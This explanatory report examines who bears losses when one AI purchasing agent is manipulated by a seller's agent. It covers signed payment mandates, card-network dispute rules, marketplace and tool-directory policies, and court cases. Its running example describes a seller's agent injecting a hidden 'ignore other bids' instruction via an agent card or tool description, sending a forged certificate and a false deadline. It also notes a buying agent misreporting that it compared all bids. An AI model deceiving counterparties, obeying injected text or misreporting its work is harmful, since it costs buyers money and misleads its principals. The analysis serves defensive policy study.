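Software that carries messages can't determine whether a deadline is genuine, so a ban on false deadlines needs someone to investigate and impose a penalty. A marketplace is better placed to do that than a protocol that also connects phone assistants to messaging apps. A signature on each message is better suited to a protocol, because software can check it without judging the content. The signature would not prevent an agent from lying, but it would make it hard to deny later that the agent sent the message.

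Companies can write extensions to A2A, and a server can mark an extension as required, so that clients without it receive an error. A group of suppliers could already require signed messages this way, without any change to the core rules. But a dishonest supplier has no reason to join them, and an honest supplier that required the extension would turn away buyers whose software lacks it. Large buyers or a marketplace would probably have to press suppliers to adopt it.

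Tracing a request through several companies is harder because each server creates its own task identifier. A request that passes from the supplier's agent to a delivery company's agent and then to the retailer's gets a new identifier at each step. A message can list related tasks, but an intermediary may leave the list empty. Even if the protocol required an identifier to link the requests, each agent would still have to recognise that its new request came from the old one.

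### The heater order over A2A

When the supplier's agent sends the false safety certificate, the buying agent can confirm that the file came from the supplier's web domain and that no outsider changed it on the way. A certificate forged by the supplier would pass both checks. A2A can carry a credential signed by the testing laboratory, which the buying agent could check, but the protocol doesn't require one.

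The false ten-minute deadline is an ordinary text message from an authenticated sender, so it passes every check. The retailer might discover the lie by asking for the same price an hour later. To prove it, the retailer would need a record of the original message that the supplier can't dispute, and the basic protocol doesn't provide one.

The hidden instruction to ignore other bids could arrive in a message or in the agent card. A model that reads the card's description to decide whether a supplier is suitable may follow a command hidden there before the two agents exchange any messages. A signature does not prevent this if the supplier wrote the command, but it does tie the command to the supplier's key. The retailer can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to read the card's address and login details, and by not letting the model drop a bidder on its own.

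A2A has no refund process, complaint procedure or rule about who pays for a loss. In all three variants the retailer has spent $9,000, and to recover it the retailer has to turn to the payment system, the marketplace or the law.

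## Agent payments: signed mandates and card network rules

The retailer's $9,000 reaches the supplier through a payment system, and payment companies have begun to write rules for purchases by agents. Card payments traditionally assume that a person clicked "buy". When an agent buys, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

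The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply that missing record. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google announced AP2, an extension of A2A, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, is now using it as one basis for standards on agent payments.

### Who signs each mandate

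AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the buyer's permission into two parts. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the seller's payment processor and the wallet that supplies the card details. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed form, which covers one exact purchase.

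If the user is present, the agent fills a cart, the seller signs it, and the user approves and signs both closed mandates. The user does this on a screen that ordinary software controls, so the language model can't alter what it shows. If the user will be away, they sign the open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them.

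| Mandate | Who signs it, and when | What it can prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The user, before the agent shops alone | Which items and sellers the user allowed |
| Open payment | The user, before the agent shops alone | The spending limit, and any limits on payees or cards |
| Closed checkout | The user at checkout, or the agent if the user is away | That the buyer's side accepted the exact cart the seller had signed |
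| Closed payment | The user at checkout, or the agent if the user is away | The amount, payee and card for that cart |

For the heater order, the retailer's purchasing manager could sign an open checkout mandate for 100 heaters that lists the acceptable product numbers and three permitted suppliers, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $10,000. The agent would then negotiate, the supplier would sign a cart for 100 heaters at $90 each, and the agent would sign closed mandates for $9,000. The supplier would check the cart against the open checkout mandate, and the wallet would check the payment against the open payment mandate.

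The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts. Each closed mandate contains a code computed from the signed cart, so if anyone changed the price by a cent, the codes would no longer match. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The supplier can't later deny the price it gave the retailer, a protection that ordinary A2A messages don't provide.

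AP2 also allows the agent's vendor to sign for the user, but the evidence is then weaker because the mandate shows only that the vendor vouched for the user's consent. If the dispute is about a fault in the vendor's agent, that evidence comes from a company with a stake in the outcome.

AP2 could also reveal the retailer's spending limit. A supplier may act as its own payment processor, and the processor has to check the payment against the $10,000 maximum. By then the price is fixed, but the supplier would know for the next order that the retailer will pay up to $100 per heater.

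### What a valid mandate leaves out

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. If an injection makes an agent choose a bad product, AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to cap the loss. In this case the cap is $10,000, more than the whole order.

Suppose the supplier's agent wins the order with the false safety certificate. The model, supplier and price are all permitted, so the order passes every signature and limit check. The mandates prove that the retailer authorised 100 of these heaters for up to $10,000. They don't show why the retailer's agent chose these heaters, because they don't include the conversation between the agents. The records would look the same if the supplier's agent had used the false deadline or the hidden instruction, or had won the order honestly.

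A person's approval can even weaken the retailer's position. If the manager reads the false certificate and signs the final cart, the supplier has her signed approval of those exact goods. An earlier version of AP2 listed six kinds of dispute. In one, the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it, and the key evidence is the user's signature. The other five are a user who falsely denies a purchase, a wrong item that the user never approved, non-delivery, a stolen account and a message altered in transit. None involves an agent deceived into making a purchase within its limits.

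That version also proposed that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the seller or the card's issuer, and on the agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that reasoned well from a forged certificate. The proposal never bound the card networks, and the current version does not cover dispute resolution.

Companies could make the mandates more useful without changing AP2. The protocol doesn't dictate what a cart contains, so the retailer could require the supplier to include the testing laboratory's name and the certificate number. The supplier would then have signed the false claim. Companies can also define new kinds of limit if they specify how software should check them. Such a limit could require a credential signed by the laboratory, which would block a certificate the supplier had forged. Neither change would help with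 the false deadline.

### Why proof of a rule is not proof of a fair price

A seller could also offer proof that its own agent followed a fair pricing rule. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, uses an economic model to examine what such proof is worth. The seller's agent and the buyer's agent each estimate the value of the product to the buyer, and each applies a rule that its owner set in advance:

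seller's price = (1 − share promised to the buyer) × seller's estimate

buyer's maximum = (1 − share the buyer requires) × buyer's estimate

The agents trade only if the supplier's price is no higher than the buyer's maximum. Suppose both rules leave 10% of the value to the buyer. The supplier's agent estimates that a heater is worth $100 to the retailer, so it asks for $90. The buying agent estimates $95, so it can pay at most $85.50. The sale fails because the agents applied the same fairness rule to different estimates, even though both could prove they followed it.

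The same equations can be applied to forged evidence, although Xie's sellers don't forge any. If a false certificate raises the buying agent's estimate to $100, its maximum rises to $90 and the sale goes through at that price. The supplier's agent can still prove that it followed its pricing rule, and the buying agent that it stayed within its limit. But if a heater without a genuine certificate is worth only $60 to the retailer, the retailer has lost $30 on each one, or $3,000 in total.

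Xie distinguishes proof of the seller's information from proof that its software followed its pricing rule. If the seller proves that its agent estimated $100, the buyer has some reason to accept a higher price, but the estimate may still be wrong. Proof that the agent followed its rule only excludes a secret markup. To verify a pricing claim fully, Xie requires evidence of what the owner authorised, which data the software used and whether the promised rule produced the price. The model multiplies the three, so the result is zero if there is no evidence about the data, even when the evidence of authority is perfect. AP2's mandates mainly provide evidence of authority.

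Such proof can still benefit both sides. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who can't verify the seller's rule demands at least 25% of the estimated value. If the seller can prove it follows a restrained rule, the buyer accepts 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they don't predict how often it would. Sellers may offer too little proof because they pay for it, while buyers save the cost of checking.

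### Other payment schemes and how far they are in use

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol sets out how an agent sends a seller an order and a payment token that stands in for the card number. OpenAI dropped its Instant Checkout feature in March 2026, but sellers still use the protocol in their own checkouts, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it stands to gain if they worry about agents.

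On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Users approve each purchase with a biometric check, such as a face scan. Under OpenAI's terms, the company neither decides nor funds refunds unless the law requires it to. The Agentic Commerce Protocol also leaves refunds and disputes to the seller.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps sellers tell approved agents from malicious bots. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, one signature proves that the network approved the agent, and a separate data object links the agent to an existing customer profile. Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens that work only with a registered agent, and records what the buyer meant to buy. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a framework that the FIDO Alliance describes as compatible with AP2.

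These schemes identify the buyer's agent and what it may do, but do little to test what the seller's agent claims. Visa goes furthest in checking the purchase, though the heater order would pass its check too. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, its network compares each agent's purchase in real time with the user's rules, such as a $100 limit on a pair of shoes.

Agent payments on the card networks are live but at an early stage. In March 2026, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live end-to-end agent payment within a regulated banking framework, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Visa reported agent purchases at European merchants in July, involving more than 30 card issuers, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*. Most agents still need the cardholder to approve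 the payment, according to Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors*, so a deceived buyer will usually have approved the purchase personally.

### How Visa and Mastercard treat a disputed purchase

A cardholder can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse a payment, which is called a chargeback. The result depends largely on what the cardholder claims. If the cardholder claims that nobody authorised an online payment, the seller normally bears the loss. However, the issuing bank usually bears it if the payment went through a card network's agent programme, with a verified agent and a token.

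A cardholder may instead accept that the agent made the purchase but complain that the goods don't match their description. The seller then bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched both the listing and the mandate. Chargeflow finds no card network rule that makes the company that supplies the agent pay in either case.

Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The agent must stay within the criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. According to Chargeflow, Visa has not created a separate procedure for disputes involving agents or explained how banks should apply the new rule in them.

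The rule seems to treat the retailer like a human buyer. It would defeat a claim that the agent acted without permission. But a person who buys misdescribed goods can dispute the payment, so a retailer whose agent bought them should be able to as well.

The rule is defensible because the seller needs to know that an order is genuine. However, the card rules place none of the loss on the vendor, which could fix the agent's weaknesses. A retailer whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction would have to claim the loss from the vendor under their contract.

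According to TinyFish, Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no category for agents, so its ordinary rules apply. In a paper for banks, Visa acknowledges that purchases with no human present still need new liability frameworks.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

By contrast, American Express announced on 14 April 2026 that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, and called this an industry first. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions for this protection and presents it as a future benefit.

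The terms apply to US credit cards that American Express issues. The agent must be registered with American Express and connected to its developer kit, and it must send the company a record of the intended purchase that the cardholder has authenticated. Eligible errors include any purchase that deviates from that record. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

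The company may refuse a claim if the recorded intent is subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It may also change the terms at any time. Cardholders keep their ordinary right to dispute a charge.

American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because, as Chargeflow points out, it runs a closed network and doesn't need thousands of banks to agree. If it bears the cost of agents' errors, it also has a reason to register only reliable agents. But the announcement doesn't explain how it will treat merchants, so the supplier might still have to repay the money.

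### The heater order in dispute

Suppose the retailer pays the $9,000 with a business card and later learns that the safety certificate was false. Disputing the payment as unauthorised would fail, because the mandates prove that the retailer authorised it. The retailer would have a much stronger claim that the heaters don't match their description. If the certificate appears in the listing or the signed cart, the supplier can't easily show that the goods match, and it would probably bear the loss. If the supplier's agent mentioned the certificate only in a message, the retailer has to prove what the message contained.

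The retailer would probably lose a dispute over the false deadline. It received the heaters it ordered at the price it accepted, so neither kind of claim fits. It would probably also lose a dispute over the hidden instruction, even though the agent ignored other bids. The retailer may have told its agent to compare three suppliers, but the mandates list only the permitted sellers, items and amounts. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* similarly argues that the records Visa requires show what was processed but not how the agent interpreted its instructions.

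Under American Express's terms, the result could depend on how the retailer worded its intent. If it asked for "100 heaters for under $100 each", it would have no claim in any of the three variants, because the purchase matches that intent. "100 heaters with a certificate from this laboratory" might cover the forgery, and "the lowest of three bids" might cover the hidden instruction if a rival had bid less. "The safest heater" might be too subjective to support a claim. The terms don't specify whether a purchase counts as an agent's error when another company's agent caused it by deception.

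The table shows who would probably bear the loss if the supplier's agent manipulated the buying agent but the order stayed within the mandate.

| Scheme | Who bears the loss | What the published rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | AP2 doesn't decide; the payment network's rules apply | How to resolve any dispute |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The seller handles refunds and disputes; the card's rules apply | Whether deceiving an agent changes the result |
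| Visa | The supplier if the heaters don't match their description; otherwise the retailer | How banks should apply the rule on agents' actions |
| Mastercard | As with Visa, under its ordinary dispute rules | How to treat purchases by agents |
| American Express | American Express if the purchase deviates from the recorded intent; otherwise its ordinary dispute process applies | Whether deception by another agent counts, and whether the supplier must repay |

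Whether the retailer recovers its money may depend more on the payment method than on the mandate. AP2 is also meant to support bank transfers and digital currencies. A payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, has no chargeback by default. Even with the same mandates and proof of the forgery, the retailer would have to recover the money from the supplier directly. In a successful card dispute, by contrast, the supplier's payment company covers the refund if the supplier can't. Neither route settles whether the sale was legally binding or who compensates an injured customer.

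Card networks also penalise sellers that attract too many disputes, but these programmes would probably not catch this supplier. In the United States, a seller reaches Visa's standard threshold only if it receives at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and these amount to at least 1.5% of its online Visa sales. At $9,000 an order, the supplier would need $13.5 million of contested sales in a month to reach the threshold.

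## Rules set by marketplaces and tool directories

Card networks deal with a purchase after it has gone wrong. A marketplace operator can act earlier, because it decides who may trade there and on what terms. AI companies have similar power over their tool directories, which are catalogues of outside software that users can add to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. For example, a heater supplier could list a tool that lets the assistant search the supplier's stock and ask for a quote.

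### Shopping agents at eBay and Amazon

In December 2025 eBay added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). A robots.txt file gives instructions to automated visitors but can't stop software that ignores them. The policy bans bots that run on language models, buy-for-me agents, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". Similar instructions apply to eBay's shopping-cart pages, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*.

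eBay later added the same list to its User Agreement, which is a contract with its users. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new clauses together. The old clause already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without eBay's express permission, so the update clarified the rule more than it changed it.

Under eBay's clause, an agent needs permission even when a person approves the order. The clause mentions human review, but it lists buy-for-me agents and language-model bots separately and covers access "for any purpose". A retailer's agent that only compared heater prices on eBay would need permission, even if the purchasing manager placed every order herself.

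Amazon has enforced its own ban by blocking Meta's agent, Muse. On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched, people who sent it to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

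A ban like this protects the heater buyer only by removing the buying agent. A hidden instruction to ignore other bids would have no effect on a purchasing manager who read the page herself. But the false safety certificate and the invented deadline could fool her as easily as they fooled the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims against anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law.

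On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that lasts while a case continues) against Perplexity. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August it threw the order out.

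The appeal depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

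Cooley points out that the result could differ for vendors whose agents have more autonomy or whose servers contact the shop directly. The judges also left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon had argued, among other things, that Comet might not choose the best price or product for the shopper. The judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Experiments such as Microsoft's simulated market make the general worry more concrete, but Amazon would need evidence about Comet itself. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

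On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling deprives website owners of control over access, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*. The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, Constantin reports. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that server evidence contradicts. If that statement was about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation concerns a fact central to the August ruling. When Amazon filed the complaint, no court had decided whether Perplexity was liable for breaching Amazon's terms.

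### What the directories forbid

Tool directories have rules about sellers' conduct as well as access. When a user asks an assistant for heaters, the model reads the descriptions of the available tools and chooses which to use, so each description serves as a sales pitch to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both regulate what developers may write in these descriptions.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the ChatGPT directory. They ban any text that would "manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins", for example by telling the model to prefer one. They also ban tool names like "best" or "pick_me". Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* likewise forbids tools from coercing Claude into using other software or interfering with Claude's use of other tools.

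| Conduct | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the model's choice of tools | Banned | Banned |
| Disparaging rivals | Banned | No express ban, though tools may not promote products or create conflict with other listed software |
| Hiding instructions | Banned, including in encoded form | Banned; people must be able to read all guidance to the model |
| Overstating what a tool does | Banned | Banned |

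OpenAI's ban on disparagement in tool descriptions covers claims that filters for hidden instructions miss, such as the kind of calm, false claim about a rival that Louck and colleagues tested. The ban applies whether or not anyone can prove the claim false. OpenAI also bans comparisons with other products in a plugin's description, which restricts honest sellers too. For example, a supplier can't use the description to tell the model, truthfully, that its heaters carry a longer warranty than a competitor's.

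### How review and removal work

OpenAI accepts submissions only from people or organisations whose identity it has verified. If a tool requires a login, the developer must supply a demonstration account. OpenAI reviews submissions before it publishes them, partly with automated checks, and may later remove a plugin that breaks the rules.

Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community". Tools that seem especially useful may go on to a slower review for "Verified" status, in which reviewers test every function. A tool runs the same way with either status, so Claude can use one that no person has tested. Some checks have little to do with honesty. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. These labels are useful because Claude may ask the user before running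 a tool that deletes something, but a dishonest supplier can fill them in correctly.

An automated scan can find a suspicious command in a tool's description, but it can't easily establish that the tool does what the description promises. In *Toolflation*, Tang and colleagues could measure exaggeration in descriptions only because they had run every tool beforehand.

Review is also unlikely to catch text that a seller writes after the review. A supplier's tool might have an honest description and behave well during review, then send a buyer a false deadline a month later. Anthropic reserves the right to test listed software at any time but accepts no obligation to monitor it.

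Users can also connect tools that are not in a directory. OpenAI lets a company's administrators add such tools to ChatGPT in a developer mode, and tells them in its *App Security Whitepaper* to monitor for prompt injection themselves.

### The heater order in a directory

Suppose the supplier lists its selling agent as a tool and the retailer's assistant uses it to ask for a quote. OpenAI permits plugins to sell physical goods, but normally requires buyers to pay on the seller's own website. Anthropic does not allow listed software to carry out financial transactions without its written permission, so the retailer would have to pay the $9,000 outside the Claude tool. This restriction doesn't prevent the tool from misleading the retailer's assistant before the purchase.

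The hidden instruction is the clearest violation. Both companies would reject it in a tool's description, and a scan has a fair chance of finding it there. If the supplier's agent sent it in a live reply, it would still break OpenAI's rule against attempts to "redirect the interaction", but OpenAI would have to notice the reply or receive a complaint before it could act. The retailer may never complain, because its agent may report that it compared all the bids.

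The false certificate breaks OpenAI's requirement that results be accurate. Anthropic's directory policy has no specific rule requiring claims about goods to be true, although listed software must also comply with the company's general usage policy. A reviewer for either directory would be testing software and would have no reason to check the certificate with the laboratory it names.

The invented deadline is also an inaccurate result under OpenAI's rule, and it is the hardest of the three to catch. A reviewer who asks for a test quote and sees "this price expires in ten minutes" has to check again later to find out whether it does. OpenAI keeps discounts and promotions out of plugin descriptions, which removes one place for false urgency, but it can still appear in a live reply when the retailer asks for a quote.

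If OpenAI or Anthropic discovered any of these tactics, its remedy would be to remove the tool, which would protect later buyers but would not return the retailer's money.

### Who bears the loss under the terms

The terms that developers accept when they submit software to Anthropic's directory contain the clearest clause on losses. The developer must "indemnify and hold Anthropic harmless" from claims related to the software or to users' interactions with it. If the retailer sued Anthropic over the heaters, the supplier would have to cover Anthropic's losses. The clause protects Anthropic only if the supplier can pay, and the retailer can't claim under it because the promise is to Anthropic.

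The access rules put responsibility on the account holder in a different way. Under eBay's clause, users promise not to use unauthorised agents, and Amazon reminded Muse's users in its notice that they had agreed to its conditions. A retailer that sends an agent to either site without permission has broken its agreement with the marketplace before any seller misleads the agent. The breach wouldn't excuse the supplier for selling misdescribed heaters, but it gives the marketplace an argument for refusing to help and the retailer a reason not to disclose how it placed the order.

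The Ninth Circuit's ruling may increase the account holder's legal risk, because if the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who can be sued. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the hacking statutes or other legal theories. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminally liable. A marketplace will seldom want to sue its own customers, but it can close their accounts.

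These terms leave the retailer with claims against the supplier and perhaps against its own agent's vendor. If the retailer sued the operator, a court might still hold the operator liable, since a contract can't always exclude liability that the law imposes.

### Should operators answer for manipulation?

The operator of a marketplace or tool directory may see hundreds of conversations involving the same supplier, while the retailer sees only one. Anthropic, for example, collects what Claude sends to a listed tool and everything the tool returns. With records like these, an operator could notice that a supplier kept offering the same price after its ten-minute deadline had passed, even if the operator knew nothing about heaters.

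Operators can also act on what they find by refusing to list a seller, removing it, or keeping it out when it returns under a new name, whereas a retailer can only decline to buy again. Under the current terms, careless tool reviews do some damage to an operator's reputation, but its users bear the financial losses. Because operators profit from the trade, making them pay for some of those losses would give them a reason to spend more on checking.

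One objection is that operators compete with the agents they would police. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity had an interest in saying so, but Amazon's conduct gives the argument some support. Amazon told Bloomberg that outside shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. Yet according to *@buyforme.amazon, Who Dis?* (Forbes, 2026), Amazon's own Buy for Me agent was placing orders with shops that had not asked for them. One stationery supplier received dozens of orders for stress balls, which it had never sold. When businesses complained, Amazon told them they could opt out by email.

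Favouritism can also be written into a directory's rules. OpenAI wants plugins to offer functions its products lack, so it has grounds to reject a tool that competes with one of its own features. It may also promote plugins with high user satisfaction, but Project Deal showed that satisfaction is poor evidence that buyers are getting a good deal. Anthropic promises to use the same review process for every developer, charge no fees, and not recommend one connector over another. But its terms let it remove software at any time, for any reason, so a seller it excluded unfairly would have little basis for a challenge.

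Liability could make this worse. An operator that had to pay for every false claim would probably exclude any seller it was unsure about, and small suppliers with genuine but unfamiliar certificates would be among the first excluded. The operator would also have to read more of the negotiations on its site. If it sells heaters too, it could learn from those messages that the retailer will pay up to $100.

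Operators also can't judge every claim. Amazon or OpenAI can confirm which company owns a listing, but usually can't tell whether a laboratory tested the heater being sold. They could require the laboratory's signature or admit only certified selling agents, but somebody would still have to vouch for the laboratory.

These objections are strong against making operators guarantee every sale, but much weaker against making them responsible for facts they already have or could easily check. Suppose the laboratory tells the marketplace that the supplier's certificate is forged, and the marketplace leaves the listing up for another month. The supplier should bear the loss of the first buyer, who ordered before the operator had any warning of the lie. A retailer that orders in the third week after the warning also has a good claim against the operator. So would a buyer harmed because the operator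 ignored repeated complaints about a false deadline, or skipped a scan that would have found a hidden instruction.

A rule like this would also need to protect sellers. The operator should have to give its reasons for excluding a seller and allow an appeal to a person who doesn't work on the operator's competing products. OpenAI's guidelines mention an appeal for tools that its automated review has flagged for incorrect labels. Extending that appeal to accusations of manipulation would be a modest change.

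### Several platforms and no one above them

Even a well-run marketplace controls only one side of some disputes. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Andrea Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers.

Amazon and Meta are already in a dispute like this. Amazon thinks Muse captures customers' login details, while Meta denies that Muse can see them. Amazon can block Muse from its site and Meta can decide which sites Muse visits, but neither has to accept the other's account. Customers who wanted Muse to shop on Amazon can't use it there.

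In the heater case, the retailer's assistant might run on one company's platform while the supplier's agent belongs to another company's marketplace. The assistant's vendor could classify the supplier's hidden text as an attack while the marketplace classifies it as advertising. The vendor could stop its agents from dealing with that supplier, but it could not make the marketplace release the conversation or refund the $9,000.

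Courts can settle such disputes, so "nobody" is too strong. But Amazon v. Perplexity took about nine months to reach an appeal ruling on a temporary order, and few retailers would spend that long over $9,000. Card payments are a better counterexample. Thousands of competing banks accept a common procedure for disputed purchases, so rival companies can agree on one when their business depends on it. However, that procedure deals with payments and wouldn't help a retailer obtain a marketplace's records.

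Baronchelli also worries that agents dealing with one another repeatedly can settle on terms no one chose, a problem that better enforcement by each platform wouldn't address. In simulated markets, both simple learning programs and agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level, and the simple programs did so without communicating. In an experiment by Baronchelli's group, a population of agents developed a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. Three heater suppliers' agents might likewise gradually raise their prices from $90 to $97. Each message would be honest and each listing would comply with the rules, so a reviewer who examined one seller at a time would find nothing wrong.

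Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by such an outcome can reach someone with the authority to correct it. For prices across a whole market, that would have to be a competition authority or someone with similar powers, because a marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale earns slightly more at $97 and so has a small incentive to leave the price there.

Stewart Gloster and colleagues want companies to plan now for disputes between automated systems, and to give customers a way to challenge the results. They would give much of this work to the trust and safety teams that already handle fraud and abuse on large platforms. But each of those teams works for one company, so the vendor's team and the marketplace's team could investigate the same ten-minute deadline and reach opposite conclusions. The retailer could then recover money only through a court, or through an arbitrator whose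 decisions both companies had agreed in advance to accept.

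## Whether a deal binds when an agent was misled: Quoine v B2C2

If the retailer sues over the heaters, the supplier will reply that its agent offered a price, the retailer's agent accepted it, and the retailer must honour the contract. Courts have had little chance to decide whether such a contract binds when one agent misled the other. The closest precedent from a senior court is probably the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which simpler trading programs made a deal at an absurd price while their owners weren't watching.

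### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, which are standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled.

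Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had given its program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange supplied too few prices to work with. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin from the customers' accounts for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

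Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Four of the five appeal judges held that Quoine had broken its contract, because the contract terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine had warned in a separate notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that this notice was not part of the contract. A marketplace that wants to cancel manipulated deals should therefore put that power in the terms its users accept.

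### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows of the mistake, the contract is void, as if it had never existed. If the other side only ought to have known, but also acted unconscionably, the contract is voidable, meaning a court can set it aside. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

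The majority therefore examined the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its offers followed from choices Boonen had made when he wrote it. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he or anyone running the program learned before the trades, so a firm that discovers another trader's mistake and leaves its program running to profit from it can't defend itself by showing that the program was designed innocently.

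B2C2 won on this test. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he did not know that Quoine's program had failed. The majority added that the customers' mistake didn't concern a term of the contract anyway. Both sides' programs had set the price as designed, and the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down.

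The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. He reasoned that a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have concluded that there had been a serious error. B2C2 itself had reached that conclusion by 6.15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have known in advance that every trade at the fallback price, in any market, would be a mistake.

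The majority thought a test like Mance's was artificial. The parties had chosen to trade without human checks, and none of them had bargained for a right to review the results. Certainty matters in such a market, because a buyer may resell within seconds. But Mance would have protected innocent third parties, and nobody argued that cancelling these trades would have harmed one, so his result seems fairer on the facts.

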